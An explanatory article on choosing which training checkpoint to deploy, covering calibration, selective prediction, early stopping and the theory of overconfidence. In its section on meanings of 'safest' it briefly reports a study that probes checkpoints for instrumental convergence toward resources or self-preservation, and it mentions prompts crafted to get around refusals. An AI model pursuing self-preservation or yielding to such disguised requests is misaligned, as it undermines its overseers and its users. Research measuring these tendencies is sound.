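# Choosing which training checkpoint to deploy

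## What a checkpoint is and what has to be chosen

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a neural network's weights at one step of training. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. At each step, the training program feeds the network a batch of examples, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program also saves the current weights to disk at intervals, so a finished run leaves a series of models, each trained for longer than the one before. A developer can release one of these models or average the weights of several. The simplest choice is the last checkpoint, saved when the planned run ends.

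Developers save checkpoints because hardware fails. *LLMTailor* (2026), which presents a tool for saving checkpoints more efficiently, calls them the main safeguard of large training runs. After a crash, the system reloads the most recent checkpoint and loses little work. A checkpoint used for recovery has to hold the weights, and *MoFa* (2025) also lists the state of the optimizer (the running statistics that set the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the seeds of the random-number generators. Using the model requires only the weights.

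Old checkpoints have uses beyond protecting the run. NVIDIA's *Best Checkpoint Saving*, a manual page for its TAO training software, recommends keeping the full history to resume from any point or to study how training went. It also warns that a run can go wrong near its end and leave the last checkpoint worse than an earlier one. Some developers publish the whole series. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) released 380 checkpoints for six language models, about 70 for each of the larger ones.

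### The parts of a selection rule

A rule for choosing a checkpoint needs a list of candidates, a measure, some data to measure on, and a way to break ties. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) formalize this in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. A finished run has checkpoints c₁ to c_T. A signal s gives each checkpoint c a score s(c; S) on a set S of held-out examples. The rule returns the checkpoint with the lowest score if the signal is a loss, or the highest if it is an accuracy. If several checkpoints tie, they count equally toward the result. Ties are not rare on small sets, since accuracy on 32 questions can take only 33 values. Chang and colleagues compare every rule with one they call "Last", which always returns c_T and needs no held-out data.

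*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) uses a typical selection rule. The paper trained language models to act in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and saved 16 checkpoints per run, one every half epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Each checkpoint played 96 games eight times each, and the paper selected the one with the highest success rate over those 768 attempts. It then tested the selected checkpoint on 134 different games and reported that result. Across 15 runs of eight epochs each, every selected checkpoint came from epoch 5 or later.

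The 96 games are a validation set, which many papers call a development set, and the 134 games are a test set. They are kept separate because every score on a finite set is partly luck. The best of 16 scores is likely to include some good luck, so the winner tends to look better on the data used to choose it than on new data, an effect called selection optimism. Chang and colleagues measure it by splitting a pool of questions in half, choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on both. Fixing the choice before using the test set keeps this optimism out of the reported result. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), for example, compared the starting model and five checkpoints on 150 items, settled on checkpoint 100, and only then ran the final 945 items.

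### Loss, accuracy and calibration

Selection rules usually compare checkpoints by loss or accuracy. Loss here means the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, averaged over all questions. If the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 80%, the loss on that question is 0.22. If it assigns 1%, the loss is 4.61. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, regardless of the model's confidence, so a correct answer given with 51% confidence counts as much as one given with 99%.

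Validation loss and task performance can favor different checkpoints from the same run. *AdaTutor* (2026) trained a language model to tutor a simulated student through school mathematics problems. Validation loss was lowest at step 120, but in complete five-turn tutoring sessions the student's accuracy was highest at step 220, at 91.92% compared with 88.55% at step 120. Step 220 was picked using these same validation sessions, so selection bias probably accounts for some of the gap.

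Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence p:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Nobody can check that equation exactly with finite data, because few answers share precisely the same confidence. The usual substitute is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

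ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n the total. Suppose that a model answers 600 questions at 90% confidence and gets 480 right, and answers 400 at 60% confidence and gets 240 right. Its accuracy in the upper bin is 80%, ten points below its confidence, and in the lower bin there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Developers can repair some miscalibration after training. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by a single number, fitted on held-out data, which makes every confidence more or less extreme. The division doesn't change which answer scores highest, so accuracy stays the same (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021). A checkpoint with poor raw calibration may therefore still be a good choice if its refinement error, the error left after the best possible correction,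 is low.

### Calibrated confidence and confidence that ranks

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Model A states 70% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 300 wrong answers. Model B states 99% on every correct answer and 95% on every wrong one. It is badly overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.28 if the bins are ten points wide, yet discarding its answers below 97% confidence removes all the errors and keeps all the correct answers.

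Discarding answers in this way is called selective prediction. The model answers when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or defers to a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate on those answers. Raising the threshold normally lowers both, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the paper's network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to answer every time. With a threshold set to keep the error rate under 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

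An operator can set the threshold by fixing the tolerable risk and maximizing coverage, or by fixing coverage and minimizing risk (*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, 2024). A clinic whose doctors have time to review a fifth of all scans would fix coverage at 80%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv note that for this purpose confidence only has to rank answers coherently and doesn't have to be a true probability. This holds as long as someone sets the threshold using the same model's results on held-out data. It doesn't hold when a person or another program treats the number as a probability, for example to weigh an 80% chance of success against the consequences of failure. Model B would be dangerous for that use, while Model A would only be uninformative. Which checkpoint has the "best" uncertainty therefore depends partly on how the deployed system uses the number.

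### Early stopping

The classic alternative to keeping the last checkpoint is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best validation result. It is meant to limit overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. Amari, Murata and colleagues published a statistical theory of early stopping in 1995. In *Early Stopping* (1998), Prechelt asked how a developer should decide when to stop. He started from the textbook procedure, in which the developer sets aside part of the training data for validation, checks the error on it every few epochs, stops as soon as the error is higher than at the previous check, and keeps the weights from that previous check.

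Real validation curves are too bumpy for training to stop at the first rise in error. One of Prechelt's curves had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began around epoch 400. Its first deep dip came at about epoch 45 and its true minimum at epoch 205, where the error was 1.1% lower. So he tested more tolerant criteria, such as stopping only after the error had risen in several successive checks. Under every criterion, the run returned the weights with the lowest validation error reached before it stopped. Over 1,296 training runs on small networks, the slower criteria improved performance on new data by about 4% on average and took about four times as long.

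The modern version of this tolerance is patience, the number of checks without improvement that a developer will accept before stopping. Lightning AI's *Deep Learning Fundamentals* explains that with a patience of 5, training ends if the validation measure has not improved within five epochs. The course also uses "early stopping" to mean finishing the planned run and then picking the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

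### Stages of training, and a choice at each

Prechelt's networks trained once, on one dataset, but a language model trains in several stages. Each stage starts from a checkpoint from the previous one, so developers have to choose which checkpoint to keep repeatedly.

Pre-training is the first and longest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of general text, which was 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest *K2-Horizon* model. When pre-training ends, developers must choose which checkpoint to carry into the next stage. The K2 Team used an average of the final checkpoints for all but its smallest model.

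Many developers then add mid-training, which continues the same task on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text with more mathematics, code and long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and what follows. Comparing mid-training checkpoints by their own scores may be wrong, since they are meant to be good starting points for further training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) selected checkpoints from an intermediate stage by their value as starting points for the next one.

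All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, these are scored with a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Between these two stages, some developers add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) followed that order in *Olmo 3*, while the K2 Team put a final round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning for its largest model. The candidate checkpoints at these stages often come from several runs. For example, Ettinger and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning at different learning rates, which control how much each update changes the model, and chose among the resulting checkpoints.

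The "last" checkpoint of a reinforcement learning run can be arbitrary. Ettinger and colleagues released their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps, then later continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. They stopped there because they ran out of computing power, while performance was still rising.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets their specifications. A release candidate is a checkpoint, or an average of several, that enters the final tests for possible deployment.

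### Three meanings of "safest"

A developer who wants the safest candidate could mean at least three things. The first is the candidate with the most reliable uncertainty, meaning that its confidence is calibrated, or at least ranks its answers well enough for someone to catch the bad ones. ECE and the risk-coverage curve measure this.

Another property to consider is robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, such as photographs taken in fog or prompts written to get around a chatbot's refusals. Good calibration on a validation set does not guarantee this robustness. In their work on recalibration, Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, but an attacker's inputs may fall outside that distribution.

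"Safest" can also mean least harmful, in that the model does not help with crimes, deceive its users or act against their instructions. Researchers can measure this for each checkpoint too. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, from supervised fine-tuning to the end of reinforcement learning, on the same 76 tasks. The tasks probe for instrumental convergence, the tendency to pursue things like resources or self-preservation as a means to some other goal. A second language model scored every response between 0 and 1, and a third rescored the responses to check the second model's scores.

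One checkpoint need not be best in all three senses. A model can be perfectly calibrated about chemistry and willing to explain how to make a poison. It can also refuse every plainly worded harmful request and give way to a disguised one. Even ordinary test scores peak at different points, as the results that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter model show:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
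|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (combined score) | 65.8 | 67.7 | **70.7** |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 94.4 | 92.4 | **95.1** |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 69.6 | **74.6** | 71.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.8 | **48.6** | 46.2 |

The final model scores best of the three on safety, and the model after preference tuning scores best on science, though a gap of two or three points on a test like GPQA could be noise. None of these rows measures calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

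A safety score can influence the choice only if the developer computes it for more than one candidate. *K2-Horizon* describes a development sequence in which the safety check comes last, after the team has prepared the model for efficient use. A check at that point can stop a release, but it cannot show whether an earlier checkpoint would have been safer.

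## Theory: why loss, accuracy and calibration are best at different times

Suppose that two checkpoints from one run sort the same held-out cases into two classes. Checkpoint A, the earlier one, is right on 88 of every 100 cases and always states a confidence of 0.90. Checkpoint B is right on 90 of every 100 and always states 0.99. With two classes, a model that gives its answer 0.90 gives the other class 0.10, so A assigns the correct class a probability of 0.10 on each of its mistakes, and B assigns it 0.01. Their average losses are:

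A: −(0.88 × ln 0.90 + 0.12 × ln 0.10) = 0.369

B: −(0.90 × ln 0.99 + 0.10 × ln 0.01) = 0.470

Checkpoint A has the lower loss, and its confidence differs from its accuracy by two points, compared with nine for B. A developer would therefore keep A if selecting on loss or calibration, but B if selecting on accuracy.

Correcting each confidence to the true frequency changes A's to 0.88 and B's to 0.90. The losses fall to 0.367 for A and 0.325 for B, so B then has the lower loss.

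| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | **90%** |
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Loss | **0.3690** | 0.4696 |
| Loss after correction | 0.3669 | **0.3251** |
| Loss removed by the correction | 0.0021 | 0.1445 |

The order changes because B's disadvantage was overconfidence, which a developer can remove after training. No adjustment of the confidences would give A the two extra correct answers. (On only 100 real cases, a difference of two answers could easily be luck, so the figures here stand for long-run rates.)

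### Splitting the loss into two errors

The last two rows of the table are the refinement error and the calibration error, which always add up to the loss. To see why, let X be an input and Y its correct class. The model f returns f(X), a list of probabilities, one per class. The loss compares this list with Y, and Risk(f) is the average loss over the whole population of cases.

Take all the inputs for which the model returns the same list q, with entry q_k for class k. Among these inputs, the classes really occur with frequencies c_k. For B, counting the chosen class first, q is (0.99, 0.01) and c is (0.90, 0.10). The average loss on this group is:

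−Σ c_k ln q_k = −Σ c_k ln c_k + Σ c_k ln(c_k / q_k)

The right-hand side just adds and subtracts the same quantity. Its first term is the entropy of c, which measures how uncertain the class remains once the model's output is known. Its second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if q equals c and positive otherwise. Averaging both terms over all groups gives:

Risk(f) = refinement error + calibration error

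A similar split holds for every proper loss, meaning a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is also proper, but it weighs the two errors differently. For one group in a two-class problem, its calibration part is (q − c)² and its refinement part is c(1 − c). This gives 0.0004 + 0.1056 = 0.106 for A and 0.0081 + 0.0900 = 0.098 for B, so B has the lower Brier score even before any correction. The logarithmic loss on a mistake grows without limit as confidence approaches 1, while the two-class Brier score never exceeds 1. The choice between two proper losses can therefore determine which checkpoint a developer keeps.

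The split also shows what recalibration can achieve. Let g be any rule that takes the model's list of probabilities and returns another list, and write g∘f for the model with this rule attached. Since g works only from the list, it has to treat all inputs in a group alike, and the best list it can return for them is c. That removes the divergence and leaves the entropy:

min over g of Risk(g∘f) = refinement error

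calibration error = Risk(f) − min over g of Risk(g∘f)

The calibration error is the part of the loss that a developer could remove by relabeling the confidences perfectly. No rule g can lower the refinement error, because g cannot restore information missing from the model's output. A reversible rule, which never maps two different lists of confidences to the same list, leaves the refinement error unchanged.

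Refinement error measures more than accuracy. In the earlier example of two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly, Model A's confidence is always 70%, while Model B's is 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. If the questions have two possible answers, Model A's refinement error is 0.61 and Model B's is zero, because Model B's confidence shows whether its answer is right. An ideal g would replace every answer given at 95% confidence with the opposite answer.

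A developer can't search over all rules g using a finite validation set. If every validation example has its own list of probabilities, some rule maps each list to the correct class, and the estimated refinement error is zero for every checkpoint. In practice, the developer can search a small family of rules instead. After each epoch, the developer fits a one-parameter correction on the validation set and records the corrected loss, then keeps the checkpoint where that loss is lowest. The estimate can still be misleading if the validation set is very small, and if the family is too simple, it will include some repairable miscalibration as refinement error.

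### Temperature scaling

The usual one-parameter family is temperature scaling. If z_k is the raw score, or logit, for class k and T is the fitted number that divides it, the softmax function gives the probabilities:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Training uses a temperature of T = 1. A larger T makes the probabilities more equal, and as T grows they approach 1/K for each of K classes. As T approaches zero, the probability of the class with the top score approaches 1.

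Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest loss on the validation set. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) instead chooses the T at which average confidence equals the share of correct answers. For checkpoint B, the two methods agree. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the scores. A confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, and 0.90 corresponds to 2.20, so B needs T = 4.60/2.20 = 2.09, while checkpoint A needs only 1.10.

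Guo and colleagues found that a single temperature was usually enough to calibrate image classifiers, although one number can't correct every pattern of error. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. When they fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers came out nearly equal. On a set of Reuters news articles, where ECE was already low, temperature scaling raised it slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%.

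With two classes, temperature scaling preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, so it doesn't change the risk-coverage curve used in selective prediction. With more classes, two inputs can swap places, because the confidence in the top class also depends on how the remaining scores are spread. A developer who needs the model to abstain should therefore check the ranking again after scaling.

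### How training produces overconfidence

A run can move from a checkpoint like A to one like B because training continues to enlarge the scores after the network has learned to classify its training examples. The loss on a single example with correct class y is:

ln(1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_y)), summing over the wrong classes k

Once the correct class has the highest score, every difference z_k − z_y is negative. Doubling all the scores makes these differences more negative, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that if a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its scores by any number above 1 lowers its training loss. Training can then always reduce the loss further by enlarging the scores, so no finite set of scores minimizes it.

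*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) observed this in networks that show grokking, where accuracy on new data rises long after accuracy on the training data is perfect. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates mostly pointed in a direction that enlarged the scores without moving the boundary between the classes.

On held-out cases, the same growth increases the loss on mistakes. Suppose further training doubles checkpoint B's scores without changing any of its answers, so its confidence rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. The loss on each correct answer falls from 0.0101 to 0.0001, but the loss on each mistake rises from 4.6 to 9.2. B's average loss almost doubles, from 0.470 to 0.919. Its refinement error stays at 0.325, and a temperature twice as large as before would restore the corrected confidence of 0.90.

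Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this happens for a linear classifier, which computes its score as a weighted sum of the input's features. They assume that some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, and that training uses plain gradient descent with a fixed step size and no penalty on large weights. After t steps the weights are:

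w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ defines the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t and stays bounded for almost all datasets. The length of w(t) therefore grows like log t, and the training loss falls like 1/t. If the maximum-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises at least as fast as log t.

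Meanwhile, the direction of w(t), which alone determines the answers, is still turning toward ŵ. It turns very slowly, with a distance from ŵ that shrinks roughly like 1/log t, so accuracy can keep improving long after the training loss has become negligible. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs:

| Epoch | Length of weights | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
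|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | **0.52** | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | **8.9%** |

Of these six checkpoints, early stopping on validation loss would keep epoch 50, which has an error rate 3.5 points higher than the last checkpoint. The loss began to rise while the network was still getting about 1% of its training examples wrong, so in practice the loss can rise before the network completely separates the training data. Guo and colleagues saw the same divergence on CIFAR-100, where test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting in terms of loss.

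Soudry and colleagues extend the proof to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer after the network's internal switching pattern has stopped changing. They also show that Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, need not converge to the maximum-margin boundary. Later results on noisy labels show that a wide margin on the training data does not guarantee good accuracy on new data.

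### Which error reaches its minimum first

Late overconfidence is common, but calibration doesn't have to peak before refinement. A simple model shows what determines the order. Suppose that two equally common classes produce inputs with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, which have different centers and the same spread. A linear classifier gives each input a score w·x and turns it into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). Two properties of the scores determine its performance:

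D = the gap between the average scores of the two classes

S = the standard deviation of the scores within one class

The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where a = D/S and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. We can think of a as the classifier's expertise. Refinement error also depends only on a, and both errors fall as a rises. S acts as the classifier's confidence, since widely spread scores give extreme probabilities. The calibration error is zero exactly when S = a.

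Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes D and S in the same proportion, so a does not change. Some multiplier therefore always makes S equal to a, and applying it is the same as temperature scaling. For example, a classifier with a 10% error rate has a = 2.56. If its scores have a standard deviation of 5.12, it is overconfident, and T = 2 corrects the overconfidence completely. In this model, the loss after temperature scaling is exactly the refinement error.

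Training doesn't tie S to a. In penalized logistic regression, the weights minimize the average loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². Lowering λ resembles training for longer. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that when λ is 1 divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps, the penalized weights and the weights reached by gradient descent point in directions at most 45 degrees apart. Their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. This match is loose, so results about λ are only a rough guide to training time.

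Now let the number of features p and the number of training examples n grow together, with p/n approaching a fixed ratio r. Let v be the variance of a feature within a class, and let m be the distance of each class center from the midpoint between them. If the features are independent within each class and m is spread evenly over them on average, D and S² settle at these values:

D → E[2ηm² / (λ + τv)]

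S² → E[(η²m²v + γrv²) / (λ + τv)²]

E is an average over the features, and η, τ and γ are constants that solve a system of equations involving λ, r and the data. The term with γr comes from the randomness of the training sample and grows with the number of features per example. It increases S but contributes nothing to D, so this noise makes the classifier both more confident and less expert.

In one case, the variances are spread evenly over their range, the best possible classifier has an error rate of 10%, and there are half as many features as examples. Calibration error and refinement error are then lowest at different values of λ, and the ordinary loss is lowest somewhere in between. Choosing λ by refinement error and then correcting the confidences gives a loss about 2% lower than choosing λ by the ordinary loss and then correcting them. Simulations with 2,000 examples closely match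 the formulas.

The order of the minima depends mainly on how useful information is distributed among the features. A feature with less variance within each class separates the classes better.

- If most features are about equally informative, calibration error reaches its minimum first, meaning at a larger λ, for almost every combination of r and difficulty. Image classifiers usually behave this way, so their best checkpoint after correction tends to come later than their best-calibrated one.
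- If a few strong features are hidden among many weak ones, refinement error reaches its minimum first. Genetic data may be like this. The best checkpoint would then come before the best-calibrated one and would still be underconfident, so its correction would need a T below 1.
- With a broad mix of strong and weak features, either order can occur, depending on r and on the error rate of the best possible classifier.

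When the two minima are far apart, selecting on refinement can lower the corrected loss by up to 25%, whichever minimum comes first. Selecting checkpoints by their loss after correction works in every regime, unlike a general preference for earlier or later checkpoints.

Two other findings support separating the errors in this way. When Guo and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in a 110-layer network, calibration kept improving well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy, which matches the first regime. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) compared a model whose penalty was tuned for loss with one whose penalty was tuned for error rate. After temperature scaling, the two models had very similar calibration. The confidences of the model tuned for error rate were also more informative, meaning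 that knowing them left less doubt about the best possible prediction.

### What the theorems on early stopping prove

Wu and colleagues also studied logistic regression without a penalty in the overparameterized case, where the features have at least as many independent directions as there are training examples. They assumed that the features are Gaussian and that the labels follow a logistic model with true weights w*. The labels are noisy, so even w* makes mistakes on new data, but the model can fit every training label, including the misleading ones.

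Their measure of calibration is stricter than the one used so far:

C(w) = E |p(w; x) − Pr(y = 1 | x)|²

Here p(w; x) is the model's predicted probability that y = 1 for input x, and Pr(y = 1 | x) is the true probability. If it rains on 30% of days, a weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. Under this definition, however, the forecaster has a large error because the true chance of rain differs from day to day. C(w) therefore includes some of what the earlier split counts as refinement error.

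Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent, if stopped at the right time, approaches the lowest possible loss as the number of training examples grows. The error C(w) is at most half of the excess loss, so it also shrinks to zero. The right time to stop is when the training loss has fallen to the level that a simplified version of w*, with only its strongest components, would have on the same data. Finding that time requires knowing w*, so they describe the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time rather than a usable algorithm.

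If training continues forever, the loss on new data grows without limit and C(w) stays above a positive constant. This result relies on the growth of the weights, which temperature scaling can counteract, but another theorem shows that in some cases temperature scaling can't fully fix the last checkpoint. The theorem assumes that only a few components of the problem carry the signal, and that the number of available directions exceeds the number of examples, n, by roughly a logarithmic factor. Every classifier that fits all the training labels then has an error rate that exceeds the best possible rate by at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). This bound shrinks so slowly that such a classifier needs exponentially many examples to make the excess error small, while early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many.

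Temperature scaling doesn't change the error rate, so it can't remove this excess. Wu and colleagues also prove that the excess error rate is at most 2√C(w) for any weights, so C(w) is at least a quarter of the squared excess at any temperature. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, both the loss and the error rate got worse once the model fitted all its training labels.

In the CIFAR-10 run, by contrast, the last checkpoint was the most accurate. CIFAR-10's labels are mostly correct, so fitting all of them does little harm. When many training labels are wrong or the outcome is partly chance, the network has to distort its boundary to fit the labels, which increases the refinement error. Whether a late checkpoint is worth recalibrating may therefore depend on how noisy the training labels are.

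*Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) proves that a very simple neural network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones for nearly all inputs as the amount of data, the width of the network and the number of training steps grow together. This is calibration in the same strict sense as in C(w). The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and training changes only the weights entering this layer. The inputs must be bounded, but the true probability of each class can depend on the input in any way.

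The training schedule for this result can be set without knowing the true probabilities. With n training examples and a chosen constant ξ between 0 and 1, a network of width n^(40(1−ξ)/3) is trained for n^(1−ξ)/8 steps, and the weights with the lowest training loss are kept. For 1,000 examples and ξ = 1/2, this is about four steps on a network with 10²⁰ hidden units. The theorem shows that early-stopped networks can learn correct probabilities in principle, but its numbers can't be used to decide when to stop a real run.

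Ji and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that early stopping is necessary. Their partial argument covers inputs that consist of a single number. Suppose a classifier trained on noisy data labels every training point correctly and doesn't change its answer between neighboring points with the same label. With high probability, its error rate then stays a fixed amount above the best possible rate, however much data it has. They point out that some rules that fit all their training data do better as the number of input dimensions rises, so the argument may not carry over to realistic inputs.

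### How far this applies to language models

The split into calibration and refinement error is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any model that outputs probabilities, including a language model choosing among answers. But it applies to only one population of cases at a time. If checkpoint B's confidence has been corrected to 0.90 but it gets only 75% of harder cases right in deployment, it is again overconfident, by 15 points.

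The theorems about training hold under narrower conditions: linear models or one-hidden-layer networks, trained by gradient descent on the same fixed dataset at every step, with a constant step size. In practice, the step size usually shrinks during training. For example, Guo and colleagues cut the learning rate of their CIFAR-100 network tenfold at epochs 250 and 375. Both its loss and its error dropped at the first cut, before the loss began to overfit.

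Whether the data repeats matters most for pre-training, where a language model typically sees most of its text about once. Each batch is then new, so the loss computed on it before the update is a loss on unseen text. Enlarging the scores lowers this loss only while the model is underconfident. Beyond that point, confident mistakes on the next batches raise the loss, and the updates reduce the scores again. The model therefore cannot separate a fixed set of examples and then inflate its scores on them. The same opening words can also continue in many ways, so no model could predict every next token with certainty.

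The theory therefore gives little reason to expect the last pre-training checkpoint to be overconfident. Soudry and colleagues mention single-pass training as an extreme form of early stopping, and Wu and colleagues cite proofs that it works about as well as early stopping in linear regression. The single-pass analysis they cite for logistic regression needs an assumption that fails in their high-dimensional setting. None of these theorems covers large language models, and text that appears many times in the training data could make the original mechanism apply again.

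Supervised fine-tuning is closer to the conditions the theory assumes. The datasets are much smaller and developers often train on them several times, as in the eight-epoch ALFWorld runs, so a large model may fit the example answers almost perfectly. If it does, validation loss should start rising before accuracy starts falling, and temperature scaling should reverse much of that rise.

The argument does not hold for reinforcement learning, because the reward is usually not a proper loss. Suppose the model believes one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another 30%, and it earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it always gives the first answer, its expected reward is 0.70. Expected reward is therefore highest when the model puts all the probability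 on one answer, even if the training data are unlimited and never repeat.

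## Experiments on classifiers: earlier, recalibrated and averaged checkpoints

A classifier's labels and its confidence in them can come from different checkpoints. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, kept the last checkpoint's labels but computed confidence from checkpoints saved earlier in the run. They had noticed that late in training, a network's confidence became less useful on easy images while still improving on hard ones.

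### Confidence on easy images gets worse

Geifman and colleagues wanted to know how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which is what selective prediction needs. They summarized the whole risk-coverage curve in one number, the area under it (AURC). With n answers sorted from most to least confident:

AURC = (1/n) Σ r_i

where r_i is the error rate among the i most confident answers. Suppose a model gives four answers and one is wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52.

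A model that makes more mistakes has a larger AURC even if it ranks its answers perfectly. Geifman and colleagues therefore defined the excess AURC, or E-AURC, as the AURC minus the area that a perfect ranking of the same answers would give. For a large test set with error rate r, that area is about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). In the example with four answers, the E-AURC is 0 for the good ranking and 0.46 for the bad one.

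Their CIFAR-100 network misclassified about 29% of held-out images. Among the half of the images with the highest confidence scores, the error rate was about 6%. If the scores had ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, the top 71% or so would have contained no errors.

Geifman and colleagues tracked the network's confidence on 10,000 held-out images over 250 epochs of training. On the 100 images where the final model was most confident, the network's classifications were correct from about epoch 25, and its confidence leveled off around epoch 80. On the 100 images where the final model was least confident, confidence kept rising until the end of training.

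They then computed the E-AURC of every checkpoint separately on the 5,000 most confident images and the 5,000 least confident. On the more confident half, the ranking improved until about epoch 130 and then got steadily worse, so the last checkpoint was among the worst of the run. On the less confident half, the last checkpoint was the best. They say the same pattern appeared in every dataset they tried.

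Their explanation is that once the easy images have almost no loss left, the updates mostly reduce the loss on hard images and disturb the scores of the easy ones. The experiment doesn't prove this mechanism. It also used the final model's confidence to select the easy images, so that model's scores for them are all close to the maximum. This may make its ranking within that group look worse than it is. The tests on whole datasets described below don't have this problem.

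Temperature scaling is little help against this kind of damage, because it leaves the ranking mostly as it was.

### Taking confidence from earlier checkpoints

Checkpoint 130's confidence on hard images is worse than the last checkpoint's, so using it for everything would be a poor solution. Geifman and colleagues designed two algorithms that take the label from the last checkpoint and use earlier checkpoints only for the probability they assign to that label.

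Pointwise early stopping looks for the best checkpoint for each level of difficulty. It needs a set of labeled images that the network didn't train on:

1. Sort these images by the last checkpoint's confidence and take the least confident third.
2. Find the checkpoint whose confidences give the lowest E-AURC on that third. Record this checkpoint and the highest confidence it gives to any image in the group.
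3. Set the group aside, sort the remaining images by the confidence of the checkpoint just found, and repeat until no images are left.

The algorithm first runs a new image through the first group's checkpoint. If the checkpoint's confidence is no higher than the recorded limit, the image's score is that confidence plus the group's number. Otherwise, the algorithm tries the next group's checkpoint. Adding the group's number ranks every image in an easier group above every image in a harder one.

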